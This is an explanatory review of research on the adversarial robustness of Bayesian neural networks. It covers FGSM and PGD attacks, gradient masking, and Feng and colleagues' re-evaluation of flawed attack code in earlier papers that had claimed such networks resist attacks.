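# The adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks: reported results and their re-evaluation

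## Bayesian neural networks and how to attack them

A Bayesian neural network has no built-in protection against adversarial attacks, the small, deliberately chosen changes to an input that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Several papers from 2018 to 2022 reported such protection. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found faults in the evaluation code behind four of these papers, then broke newly trained Bayesian networks with standard attacks.

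An ordinary neural network computes its output from the input and from a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training looks for a single setting of the weights that fits the training data, and the finished network uses that setting for every prediction. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over the weights instead. The distribution starts as a prior p(w), which the designer picks before seeing any data, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

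p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

Here D is the training data, and p(D | w) measures how well a network with weights w fits it. A modern network usually has far more weights than the data can determine, so many different settings of the weights fit about equally well, and the posterior spreads over them.

To classify a new input x, the BNN averages class probabilities over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ p(y | x, wᵢ)

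This average is the posterior predictive mean, and the BNN's answer is the class with the highest average probability. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice one draws n sets of weights from the posterior, runs the n networks and averages their outputs. An attacker who fools only a few of the networks may not shift the average enough to change the answer.

### Four ways to approximate the posterior

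Drawing from the posterior is the hard part. Feng and colleagues tested four methods, which differ a good deal in how close they come.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** comes closest to the exact posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior density, and records the particle's position at intervals as a sample. In the long run the samples follow the exact posterior, but there is no sure test of whether a given run has been long enough. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the computation equalled more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Even so, separate runs settled into different regions for some of the weights, although the problem did not show up in the predictions.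 Because HMC takes so much computation, Feng and colleagues could use it only for a network of about 100,000 weights.

**Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI)** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to minimise its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the usual "mean-field" version, each weight has its own independent Gaussian. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) showed how to learn these Gaussians with ordinary gradient updates. The method takes little compute but is rather crude, since a single Gaussian cannot cover a posterior with many separate peaks. Izmailov and colleagues compared it with HMC on CIFAR-10. Mean-field inference chose the same class as HMC for 88.75% of test images, while one HMC run agreed with the others on 94.01%. An ensemble of 50 separately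 trained ordinary networks agreed with HMC more often than mean-field inference did, on 91.52% of images.

**Monte Carlo dropout (MCD)** is based on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network at each step. MCD also switches off random units at test time and treats each resulting network as a posterior sample. It is popular largely because it requires hardly any change to ordinary training.

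**Function-space variational inference (FSVI)** also fits a simpler distribution by optimisation, but over the functions the networks compute, because very different weights can give the same function. Rudner, joint first author of *Attacking Bayes*, developed it with other colleagues in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). Feng and colleagues regard it as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates.

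None of the three variational methods is guaranteed to reach the true posterior in a realistic network. Izmailov and colleagues did not compare MCD or FSVI with HMC, so the figures above apply only to PSVI. When a BNN proves not to be robust, its defenders can always blame a poor approximation of the posterior, but that argument is weakest for HMC.

### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

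Take an image x with true class y, and let the loss be L(x, y) = −log p(y | x), which grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. An attacker looks for the change η that raises the loss most while moving no pixel by more than a radius ε:

maximise L(x + η, y) over all η with max |ηₖ| ≤ ε

If the model misclassifies x + η, then x + η is an adversarial example. With pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the usual radii are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Researchers chose these values partly because standard models misclassify every image when attacked at these radii.

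The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises for each pixel. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change of at most ε per pixel could raise it more. Each pixel adds only a small increase, but the increases add up over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

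The loss is not a straight line, though, and the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to what happens some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
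4. Clip every pixel back to within ε of its original value, and to the range 0 to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

PGD40 is PGD with 40 steps. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. Any such score is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas the defence's inventor has to show that no attack can succeed.

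Feng and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model and can draw samples from its posterior. Most earlier work on BNNs made the same assumption, as do the main attacks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025). The assumption favors the attacker, but it prevents secrecy from being mistaken for robustness. The attacker still cannot predict which networks the defender will draw from the posterior when the attacked image arrives.

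### Why a BNN might resist

Training data constrain a BNN's sampled networks on familiar images but leave them free to differ elsewhere. If an attack makes an image unlike the training data, the networks should disagree, and that disagreement could be used to detect the attack. Feng and colleagues themselves call it plausible that a BNN's uncertainty would expose adversarial examples. But an attacker can keep searching for an image on which most of the networks make the same mistake.

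*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason why Bayesian neural networks might resist these attacks. It considers an idealised limit of very large networks and unlimited data, in which all the sampled networks agree on real images. Each network's loss can then rise only in directions that lead away from the real images. For every network whose loss rises in one such direction, the posterior contains an equally probable one whose loss rises in the opposite direction. The gradients therefore cancel when averaged over the posterior, leaving an attacker with no direction to follow. This result concerns only the gradient at the starting image. It doesn't establish whether there is a misclassified image nearby, or how much of the cancellation remains in a network of ordinary size.

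### Attacking an average

An attacker with n sampled networks can combine them in two ways that look almost the same. Write pᵢ for the probability that network i gives to the true class, and p̄ for the average of these. One option is to raise the loss of the mean prediction, −log p̄. The other is to raise the mean of the individual losses, (1/n) Σᵢ (−log pᵢ), which amounts to averaging the networks' loss gradients. The BNN predicts with the mean, so the first option goes after what the BNN actually does. Its gradient is

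∇(−log p̄) = −Σᵢ∇pᵢ / Σⱼpⱼ = Σᵢ (pᵢ / Σⱼpⱼ) · ∇(−log pᵢ)

where the last step uses ∇pᵢ = −pᵢ ∇(−log pᵢ). So the correct gradient is also an average of the individual loss gradients, but a weighted one, and each network's weight is its share of the total probability on the true class. Networks that are still right count for a lot, and networks already fooled count for little. A plain average gives them all 1/n.

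Suppose network A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and network B gives it 0.1, so the mean prediction is 0.5. The gradient of the loss of the mean prediction weights the two networks' loss gradients by 0.9 and 0.1, whereas the gradient of the mean of the losses weights them equally. An attacker can make one of two changes to the image. The first lowers B's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 and leaves A's unchanged. This nearly doubles the mean of the losses, from 1.20 to 2.36, but reduces the mean prediction only to 0.455. The second lowers A's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged, which raises the mean of the losses only to 1.50 but reduces the mean prediction to 0.3. An attacker who maximises the mean of the losses wrongly picks the first change, although the second lowers the mean prediction more.

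The difference is larger than the weights alone indicate, because a fooled network also tends to have the steeper loss. In a two-class problem the slope of −log p with respect to the network's raw score has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 for the good network and 0.9 for the fooled one. A plain average therefore puts nine times as much emphasis on the network that is already fooled. With the correct weights, the emphasis is equal (0.9 × 0.1 against 0.1 × 0.9). If the fooled network's p falls to 0.001, the correct gradient puts about 90 times as much emphasis on the good network.

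When all the networks give the same probability, the weights are equal and the two gradients are the same, as they are at the starting image in Carbone and colleagues' limit. The gradients differ as soon as the networks disagree. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) notes that the two are equal in general only for a linear loss, and the logarithmic loss that nearly everyone uses is not linear. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the mean prediction.

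The attacker must also decide how many networks to draw. Däubener and Fischer found that attacks grew stronger with more samples, because a larger sample gives a steadier attack direction. The number of networks the defender used made almost no difference. Under a one-step attack that used 100 samples, their FashionMNIST BNN kept 35.8% accuracy when it predicted with one network and 36.5% when it averaged 100. Arce and colleagues point out that the correct gradient is a ratio of two averages, so a plain estimate from a finite sample is biased, and they give a more elaborate, unbiased estimator. Feng and colleagues drew ten new networks at every step and saw no need for more.

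*Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) reduced computation further by attacking one ordinary network whose weights were the posterior means, then testing the resulting images on the full BNN. On MNIST, a single FGSM step of this kind was about as effective as FGSM with five sampled networks, and took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. PGD worked less well because its many steps fitted the images too closely to that one network.

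### Masked gradients and the early warnings

All these attacks need a useful gradient. Sometimes a model looks robust only because its gradients are zero, random or numerically broken, even though adversarial examples exist within the radius. This is called gradient masking, and BNNs are prone to it in at least two ways. Their randomness makes the gradient from any single sampled network unreliable. They can also saturate, which means that the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1, so the loss is flat and the computed gradient is zero. Däubener, Frank and colleagues found saturation in their own BNNs and got around it by attacking the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities.

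Athalye and colleagues had described the general problem two years earlier and listed symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious. One is that a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, and another is that an attack without access to gradients beats one that has it. Random sampling within the radius may also find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. The last two symptoms are that enlarging the radius does not make the attack succeed more often, and that accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

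Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The defence most similar to a BNN was stochastic activation pruning, which drops units at random at test time, much as MCD does. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used many steps, summed the gradients from ten random draws at each step, and fixed a numerical instability. Their attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a radius of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Another defence resized and padded the image at random. Its accuracy was 32.8% under its inventors' strongest attack, but averaging over the randomness reduced it to 0%.

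A warning about BNNs in particular followed in 2019. Liu and colleagues had proposed *Adv-BNN* (2018), a BNN that learns from adversarial examples during training, and had reported better robustness than the same kind of training gives an ordinary network. Their attack drew one new random network at each step. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, re-ran the released model on STL-10, another set of photographs, and averaged the gradient over many draws at each step:

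| Model and attack | Radius 0.035 | Radius 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Ordinary network with adversarial training, PGD | 30.6% | 10.8% |

The lead over the ordinary network disappeared, and Zimmermann concluded that there was "no strong evidence" of extra robustness. The test covered only one dataset, because the published code had problems on the others. Zimmermann had also tuned the ordinary network to be stronger than the original baseline. A version of Adv-BNN that trained against the averaged attack scored 31.2% and 13.4%, slightly ahead of the ordinary network, but Zimmermann thought the choice of training settings might explain the margin. The true robust accuracy of these BNNs may well be even lower, because Zimmermann's attack used the plain average of the loss gradients, the weaker of the two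 options.

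## Claims of robust accuracy and the errors in their attack code

Zimmermann re-tested a BNN that had been trained on adversarial examples. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues made the bolder claim that a BNN resists gradient-based attacks without such training, because its posterior averages over many networks. They supported this claim with a theorem and an experiment. Nobody has refuted the theorem, but no real network meets its conditions, and the experiment relied on faulty attack code.

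### Why the gradients should cancel

The images that look like digits form a thin surface, which Carbone and colleagues call the data manifold, inside the 784-dimensional space of all possible images. In the idealised limit of the theorem, each network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss can rise only in directions that lead away from real images, and any remaining gradient must be orthogonal to the surface. If real images filled the whole space, there would be no such direction, and a gradient attack would have no gradient to follow.

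The cancellation also requires that each network have a counterpart with the opposite gradient. If a network has gradient v at some image, adding a small correction to its function gives a function with gradient −v there. The correction is zero on all real images but reverses the slope off the surface at that one image. An unlimited network can represent the corrected function, so some other setting of the weights produces it. The two settings are equally probable under the posterior if the prior gives them equal probability.

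Pairs like these suggest that the average gradient is zero, but they don't prove it, because the posterior might still put more probability on one side. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published Carbone and colleagues' 2020 paper, called the proof incomplete for this reason. Another reviewer suggested a shorter proof, in which the posterior narrows to a single best setting of the weights as data accumulate. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, explain that this does not work because the BNN would then be exactly as robust as one ordinary network, and ordinary networks are vulnerable. They also call the cancellation in the 2020 paper a conjecture, and set out to prove it.

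The first proof by Bortolussi and colleagues assumes a "flat" prior, meaning that shifting a set of functions by any fixed function leaves its probability unchanged. Every off-surface gradient is then as likely as its opposite. However, no proper probability distribution can be flat over an unlimited range. They acknowledge this problem for the prior, but it also affects the gradients, whose average is not well defined if all values from minus infinity to infinity are equally likely.

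A February 2024 revision uses Gaussian processes instead. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. A BNN becomes a Gaussian process when it is infinitely wide. The new proof assumes infinite width, a kernel of a certain form, and data that lie on a linear subspace, which is a flat surface.

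The kernel of a wide, fully connected network shows why flatness helps. It depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and on their dot product. The average output at x is a weighted sum over the training images xᵢ:

m(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

If x moves off the subspace by a distance t in a direction u orthogonal to it, its dot product with every training image stays the same, because u is orthogonal to all of them. Its squared length grows from |x|² to |x|² + t². So m depends on t only through t², and its slope at t = 0 is exactly zero.

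By the same calculation, the slope is generally nonzero when t is nonzero, which makes the theorem weak as a defence. An attacker who starts PGD at a random point near the image is already off the surface and may have a usable gradient from the first step.

### The 2020 experiment

Carbone and colleagues expected the averaging to give "considerable protection" in ordinary-sized networks too. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the average gradient shrank as they added neurons and training points. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, it shrank as they averaged over more posterior samples, and was close to zero with 100 samples. But averaging 100 unrelated gradients would shrink them to about a tenth of their size without any special symmetry, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. They also recognised that small gradients alone don't protect a network, because FGSM uses only the gradient's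 sign.

They therefore attacked 500 test images at radius 0.1, using 250 posterior samples to compute each gradient. PGD took 15 steps. For comparison they added random noise of the same size, moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| BNN | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, PSVI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
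| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, PSVI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either attack. For the MNIST network trained with HMC, noise fooled the network on 55 more images than FGSM did. Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm that the gradients had vanished, leaving the attacks with no direction to follow.

Noise lowered accuracy more than the attack did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. The noisy images all lie within the attacker's radius, so robust accuracy on those 500 images is at most 85.0%, not 97%. PGD was also weaker than FGSM in three rows, which is another symptom on Athalye and colleagues' list. Two of those gaps are five images or fewer, but the gap on FashionMNIST with PSVI is 41 images. None of the four NeurIPS reviewers questioned the attack code.

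### Three faults in the attack

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three problems. First, the code averaged the networks' loss gradients instead of attacking the loss of the mean prediction, so it gave too much weight to networks it had already fooled.

The second problem was saturation, caused by very large logits (a network's raw scores). Softmax converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than about 100, the other classes' probabilities are too small for 32-bit arithmetic and round to 0, which makes the computed gradient 0 as well. FGSM changes the image according to the sign of the gradient, which is also 0, so it returns the image unchanged. The evaluation then counts that image as having withstood an attack.

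Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large fraction of the images. This would explain why the reported 96.0% and 97.0% are so close to the accuracy on clean images, which they measured at 95.89%. To fix this, they divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack. This reduces a lead of 150 to 1.5, and against a single rival class the probability of the true class drops from 100% to 82%, so the gradient is no longer zero. They then tested the attacked images on the network with its original logits, so the rescaling could not make the network look weaker than it was.

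Large logits may also explain another result of the 2020 paper. Across more than 1,000 networks, Carbone and colleagues found that more accurate HMC networks were also more robust under FGSM, and that wider networks tended to be more robust. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones were less robust. If the more accurate HMC networks were also more confident, more of their gradients would have been zero, and they would have looked more robust for that reason alone.

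The third fault is the double softmax. Attack software usually takes logits, the outputs of an ordinary network, and applies softmax as part of the loss. A BNN has to average probabilities, so its outputs are already probabilities. The code passed them to PyTorch's standard cross-entropy loss, which applied softmax a second time.

Suppose there are ten classes and the BNN is certain of the right answer, so that the true class has probability 1 and the other nine have 0. The second softmax turns the 1 into

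e¹ / (e¹ + 9e⁰) = 2.718 / 11.718 ≈ 0.232

and the loss is −log 0.232 ≈ 1.46. If the BNN is certain of a wrong answer, the true class gets e⁰ / (e¹ + 9e⁰) ≈ 0.085, and the loss is about 2.46. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0 for a certain right answer and grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches 0. With the double softmax, the attacker has to work with a loss that can never leave the range from 1.46 to 2.46.

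Feng and colleagues found this error in the code of all the earlier papers they examined, and say that it weakens the attack. They don't report the effect of each correction separately, so it is hard to tell how much this error mattered here. FGSM and PGD don't depend on the size of the gradient, so a flatter loss weakens them little as long as the gradient still points the right way. Most of the weakening probably came from the exact zeros.

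### The corrected attack and its radius

With all three faults corrected, the HMC network's accuracy was 11.62% under FGSM and 2.19% under PGD40, and the PSVI network's was 51.45% under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD40. The 40-step PGD attack now reduced accuracy more than the single-step FGSM attack, as it should.

However, the whole fall from 97.0% to 2.19% should not be attributed to the code. Carbone and colleagues attacked at radius 0.1. The results table in *Attacking Bayes* gives no radius, but Feng and colleagues describe the re-attack in their appendix at 0.3, and the attack function they reprint there uses 0.3 by default. If the radius was 0.3, the corrected attack could change each pixel three times as much as the original. The corrected attack also took 40 steps instead of 15.

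The result shows that these BNNs have no useful robustness at 0.3, the standard MNIST radius, where ordinary networks also lose nearly all their accuracy. It does not show how robust they are at 0.1, the radius of the original claim, because Feng and colleagues do not report running the corrected attack on the same networks at that radius. Their closest test used their own HMC network for FashionMNIST, which kept 6.73% accuracy under PGD40 at 0.1. Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% for their FashionMNIST network.

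### Attacks without gradients

If masked gradients were the problem, an attack that needs no gradient should find adversarial images that PGD missed. Two of the authors of the 2020 paper, Wicker and Laurenti, had already helped to run such a test. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, attacked BNNs trained with five inference methods, at radius 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. They compared PGD with three alternatives:

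- **Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO)** estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the loss responds.
- **A surrogate attack** trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions, attacks that network, and tries the resulting images on the BNN.
- **A genetic algorithm** starts from a set of random changes to the image, keeps those that raise the loss most, combines and mutates them, and repeats.

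On MNIST, the HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective, which would put the weakest of these networks below 60%. The surrogate attack also beat PGD, even though it never queried the BNN while searching for an adversarial image. ZOO did about as well as PGD. On FashionMNIST, the genetic algorithm was up to 30% better than PGD against HMC networks, but slightly worse against the other BNNs.

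The genetic algorithm's advantage may be partly due to a weak PGD attack, which took only five steps. Still, PGD missed adversarial images that existed within radius 0.1, which is gradient masking whether the gradients cancelled, as the theorem predicts, or were rounded to zero. Yuan and colleagues note that the HMC networks still held up considerably better than ordinary networks usually do. But a genetic algorithm is a crude way to search 784 dimensions, and a better attack might have found more adversarial images.

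Yuan and colleagues also found that PGD worked better against methods that approximated the posterior more roughly. PGD reduced MNIST accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing, against SWAG, a method that takes little compute and fits a Gaussian around the weights visited during ordinary training. This is expected from the theorem, since the cancellation depends on having the true posterior.

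Bortolussi and colleagues nevertheless report that BNNs also resist gradient-free attacks. They used ZOO to attack the most accurate networks from the experiment with more than 1,000 networks. HMC networks resisted best, then PSVI networks, then ordinary ones. Bortolussi and colleagues present the results only as plots of how far the attack moved the predicted probabilities, so there is no robust accuracy to compare with other work. The three types are also hard to rank directly because the attack reused the settings of the earlier experiment, in which each type had a different radius based on its average robustness.

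The choice of ZOO is also a problem. Bortolussi and colleagues chose it because it had worked against networks that hide their gradients. It helps when a defence contains a step that software cannot differentiate. But if the loss is flat around the image, a small change to the input doesn't change the loss, so ZOO's estimate of the gradient is also zero. Yuan and colleagues had already found that ZOO did no better than PGD on HMC networks, while the genetic algorithm did much better. Bortolussi and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that BNNs are robust, but did not use its strongest attack.

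They did add the comparison with ordinary networks that a NeurIPS reviewer had asked for. On 1,000 MNIST images, PGD left an ordinary network with 1.45% accuracy and an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks with 0.3%, while a BNN trained with PSVI kept 89.8%. So averaging many networks gives no protection in itself, and the BNN's higher accuracy must have another cause. Either the theorem or masked gradients could explain it, and this comparison cannot show which does.

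The 2024 revision does not address the criticism. Its attack formula still averages the networks' gradients, and it does not cite *Attacking Bayes*, though that paper appeared the same year and the revision may have come first. In a new table, an HMC network on MNIST has an accuracy of 91.4% on clean images, and 87.6% under FGSM and 86.4% under PGD at radius 0.1. PGD is now slightly stronger than FGSM, which removes at least one warning sign. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem and object only that it does not seem to account for the behavior of finite networks. They also cite a 2021 Oxford thesis by Arno Blaas, which compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

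### A penalty that was meant to add robustness

In *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a training penalty intended to limit how strongly the network amplifies small changes to its input. Feng and colleagues trained such a BNN on MNIST with the published code and found several faults in the attack.

The attack computed each gradient from a single network drawn at random, although the BNN averages the predictions of several networks. It also applied softmax twice. The PGD step size was 10,000 according to the text of Feng and colleagues and 100,000 in the code they reprint, for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. At either step size, one step moves each pixel to the edge of its permitted range, and the next may move it to the opposite edge. PGD therefore cannot refine its search in small steps and instead makes 15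 full-size FGSM jumps, each overwriting the one before.

The corrected attack averaged the predictions of 20 sampled networks, removed the extra softmax and used steps of a tenth of the radius:

| Radius and attack code | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16, original | 44.23% | 11.38% |
| 0.16, corrected | 24.04% | 4.22% |
| 0.3, original | 25.30% | 3.64% |
| 0.3, corrected | 8.63% | 0.04% |

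Feng and colleagues label the second row of their table 0.10, but their appendix gives a radius of 0.16 for both runs. They chose that radius because Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit there.

The errors mattered less in this case than in the first. Even with the original code, accuracy under PGD was only 11.38%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Correcting the code weakened this result only slightly.

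Zhang and colleagues, however, proposed that their penalty makes a BNN more robust. Testing that requires a second BNN, trained without the penalty and attacked with the corrected code. Feng and colleagues say they found no significant gain from the penalty, but their table doesn't include a BNN trained without it. The penalty may still add a few percentage points of accuracy at small radii. It makes no practical difference at a radius of 0.3, where the corrected PGD attack left 0.04% accuracy.

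## New accuracy tests of four inference methods, and training against attacks

Feng and colleagues turned the errors they had found into a list of checks for anyone who attacks a BNN, and then trained and attacked BNNs of their own. The checks are roughly these:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, since the BNN answers with that average.
2. Remove the extra softmax, which flattens the loss that the attacker has to follow.
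3. Freeze the normalisation layers, but keep dropout and other random parts switched on. A batch-normalisation layer in training mode rescales an image's signals using the other images in its batch, so the prediction for one image depends on which others come with it.
4. Watch the gradients during the attack, since PGD cannot move if they are zero.
5. Enlarge the radius. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so if a model still clearly beats guessing there, the attack is faulty.
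6. If the model still holds up, attack a fixed network with weights taken from the posterior, and try the resulting images on the BNN. A fixed network gives steady gradients. Däubener and colleagues had already used this kind of transfer to save computation.
7. If PGD fails, try AutoAttack, a bundle of different attacks with no settings to tune. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as a standard for evaluating robustness.
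8. Fit the attack to the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, the attack has to lower the uncertainty as well as cause an error.

Checks 4 to 7 are mainly for models that seem robust. Feng and colleagues did not run AutoAttack because PGD broke all of their own networks.

### Four inference methods under the same attack

They trained BNNs with HMC, MCD, PSVI and FSVI, and ordinary networks for comparison. There were two architectures, a four-layer convolutional network (CNN) and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. HMC was too costly for ResNet-18. The attacks were FGSM and PGD40, with ten posterior samples at each step, and the BNNs predicted with 100 samples. The radii were the usual 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy in percent on clean images, under FGSM and under PGD40:

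| Method | MNIST, CNN | FashionMNIST, CNN | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 / 21.44 / 0.57 | 92.33 / 32.79 / 6.73 | – |
| MCD | 99.39 / 10.19 / 0.52 | 93.04 / 18.45 / 5.37 | 94.12 / 26.45 / 4.23 |
| PSVI | 99.21 / 2.60 / 0.64 | 92.58 / 13.95 / 5.50 | 94.75 / 37.17 / 5.25 |
| FSVI | 99.27 / 41.94 / 0.60 | 92.58 / 23.93 / 5.45 | 93.48 / 43.85 / 5.18 |
| Ordinary network | 99.34 / 37.18 / 1.10 | 92.27 / 34.73 / 8.02 | 93.46 / 23.95 / 4.74 |

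Under PGD, every BNN is less accurate than random guessing. The ordinary CNN is slightly ahead of all four BNNs on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. The largest lead any BNN has over the CNN in the table is PSVI's on CIFAR-10, 5.25% against 4.74%, and PSVI's figure has a reported spread of 2.27 points. Feng and colleagues believe the attack could reduce accuracy to 0%, but they did not tune it to do so. Since the ordinary networks also kept up to 8% accuracy, the remaining accuracy probably reflects the limits of the attack.

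ResNet-18 gave similar results on the two easier datasets, apart from one odd entry. With MCD on MNIST, its accuracy under PGD was 5.20%, while the other ResNets were below 0.4%. The 5.20% looks like a copying error, because the clean and FGSM accuracies in that row are identical to those of the MCD CNN, whose PGD accuracy is 0.52%.

The FGSM results alone would have been misleading. On CIFAR-10, FSVI kept 43.85% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 23.95% for the ordinary network, but PGD reduced the two to 5.18% and 4.74%. On MNIST, FGSM left FSVI with 41.94% and PSVI with 2.60%, although PGD defeated both almost completely. FGSM takes a single step, so the damage it does depends on how much the loss surface curves along that step. Training methods can differ in this curvature without differing in whether adversarial images exist.

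Radii this large could hide a modest advantage for BNNs. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks at smaller radii and varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and number of training epochs. Robust accuracy at small radii changed a good deal with these settings and with the random seed. Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for BNNs, but they plotted the range between the best and worst settings, which could easily hide an advantage of a few points.

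### How much the HMC result can show

HMC matters most in this experiment because the other three methods approximate the posterior only roughly. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth found that common methods, including variational inference, do not update consistently and forget old data when they learn from new data in sequence.

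The description of the HMC run in Feng and colleagues' appendix does not match their results. According to the appendix, they applied HMC to MNIST, trained on 10,000 images and reached about 96% accuracy. Their table lists 99.26% on MNIST, level with the other methods, and also includes a FashionMNIST result. The appendix may describe the HMC network from their re-evaluation of Carbone and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 95.89%, but this is a guess. The size of the network is also unclear. Feng and colleagues give it as 100,000 weights, but one layer of the CNN in their appendix connects at least 1,600 inputs to 256 units, which alone requires more than 400,000 weights.

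If the appendix describes the chain behind the table, that chain was short. It discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 per sample. With the usual unit mass for HMC's simulated particle, a weight moves by about 0.02 per sample. Each sample starts with a new random velocity, so the movements partly cancel, and a weight that the data don't constrain drifts by only about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 over the kept samples. Under a prior with variance 1, which Feng and colleagues used for PSVI, such a weight should typically vary by about 1 in either direction. The run took 200 × 20 = 4,000 gradient computations, a tiny fraction of what Izmailov and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

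The 100 samples therefore probably come from one small region of the posterior. They show that HMC on this budget gives no protection, but they are weaker evidence about the exact posterior, which may spread over many separate regions. Feng and colleagues leave open how robust a larger network trained with HMC would be. Reaching more regions might not help by itself, because separately trained networks usually reach separate regions, and PGD also broke Bortolussi and colleagues' ensemble of such networks.

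### Training BNNs on attacked images

The most successful defence for ordinary networks is adversarial training, which attacks the current network at every training step and trains it on the attacked images. According to Feng and colleagues, only defences of this kind have held up against attacks at the standard radii. Several groups have tried it with BNNs. Liu and colleagues did so in *Adv-BNN*, which Zimmermann later re-attacked. In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense*, Doan and colleagues (2022) observed that applying adversarial training directly to a BNN can make the posterior collapse, so that the sampled networks become nearly the same, and proposed a different training objective to prevent this. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker and colleagues (2021) changed the objective to obtain provable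 guarantees.

Feng and colleagues object that none of these methods approximates a valid posterior any more. Variational inference rests on an identity:

log p(D) = F(q) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D)), where F(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The left side does not depend on q, so raising F(q) lowers the divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. The identity holds for one fixed dataset D, whereas adversarial training replaces the images with attacked ones that change as the weights change, and some methods add a further penalty. The optimisation still produces a distribution over weights, but that distribution no longer approximates the posterior of the original model.

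As a result, there is no longer a good reason to read the disagreement among the sampled networks as the uncertainty that Bayes' rule assigns, though the trained networks may still be robust. Feng and colleagues also complain that earlier work on defences measured only accuracy.

Feng and colleagues criticize Wicker and colleagues' attack code, which also averaged gradients and applied softmax twice. With that code, an HMC network had 40% robust accuracy on FashionMNIST at radius 0.1, but Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%. This may be an extrapolation from the 6.73% they report for their own HMC network, since they do not report re-attacking Wicker and colleagues' networks.

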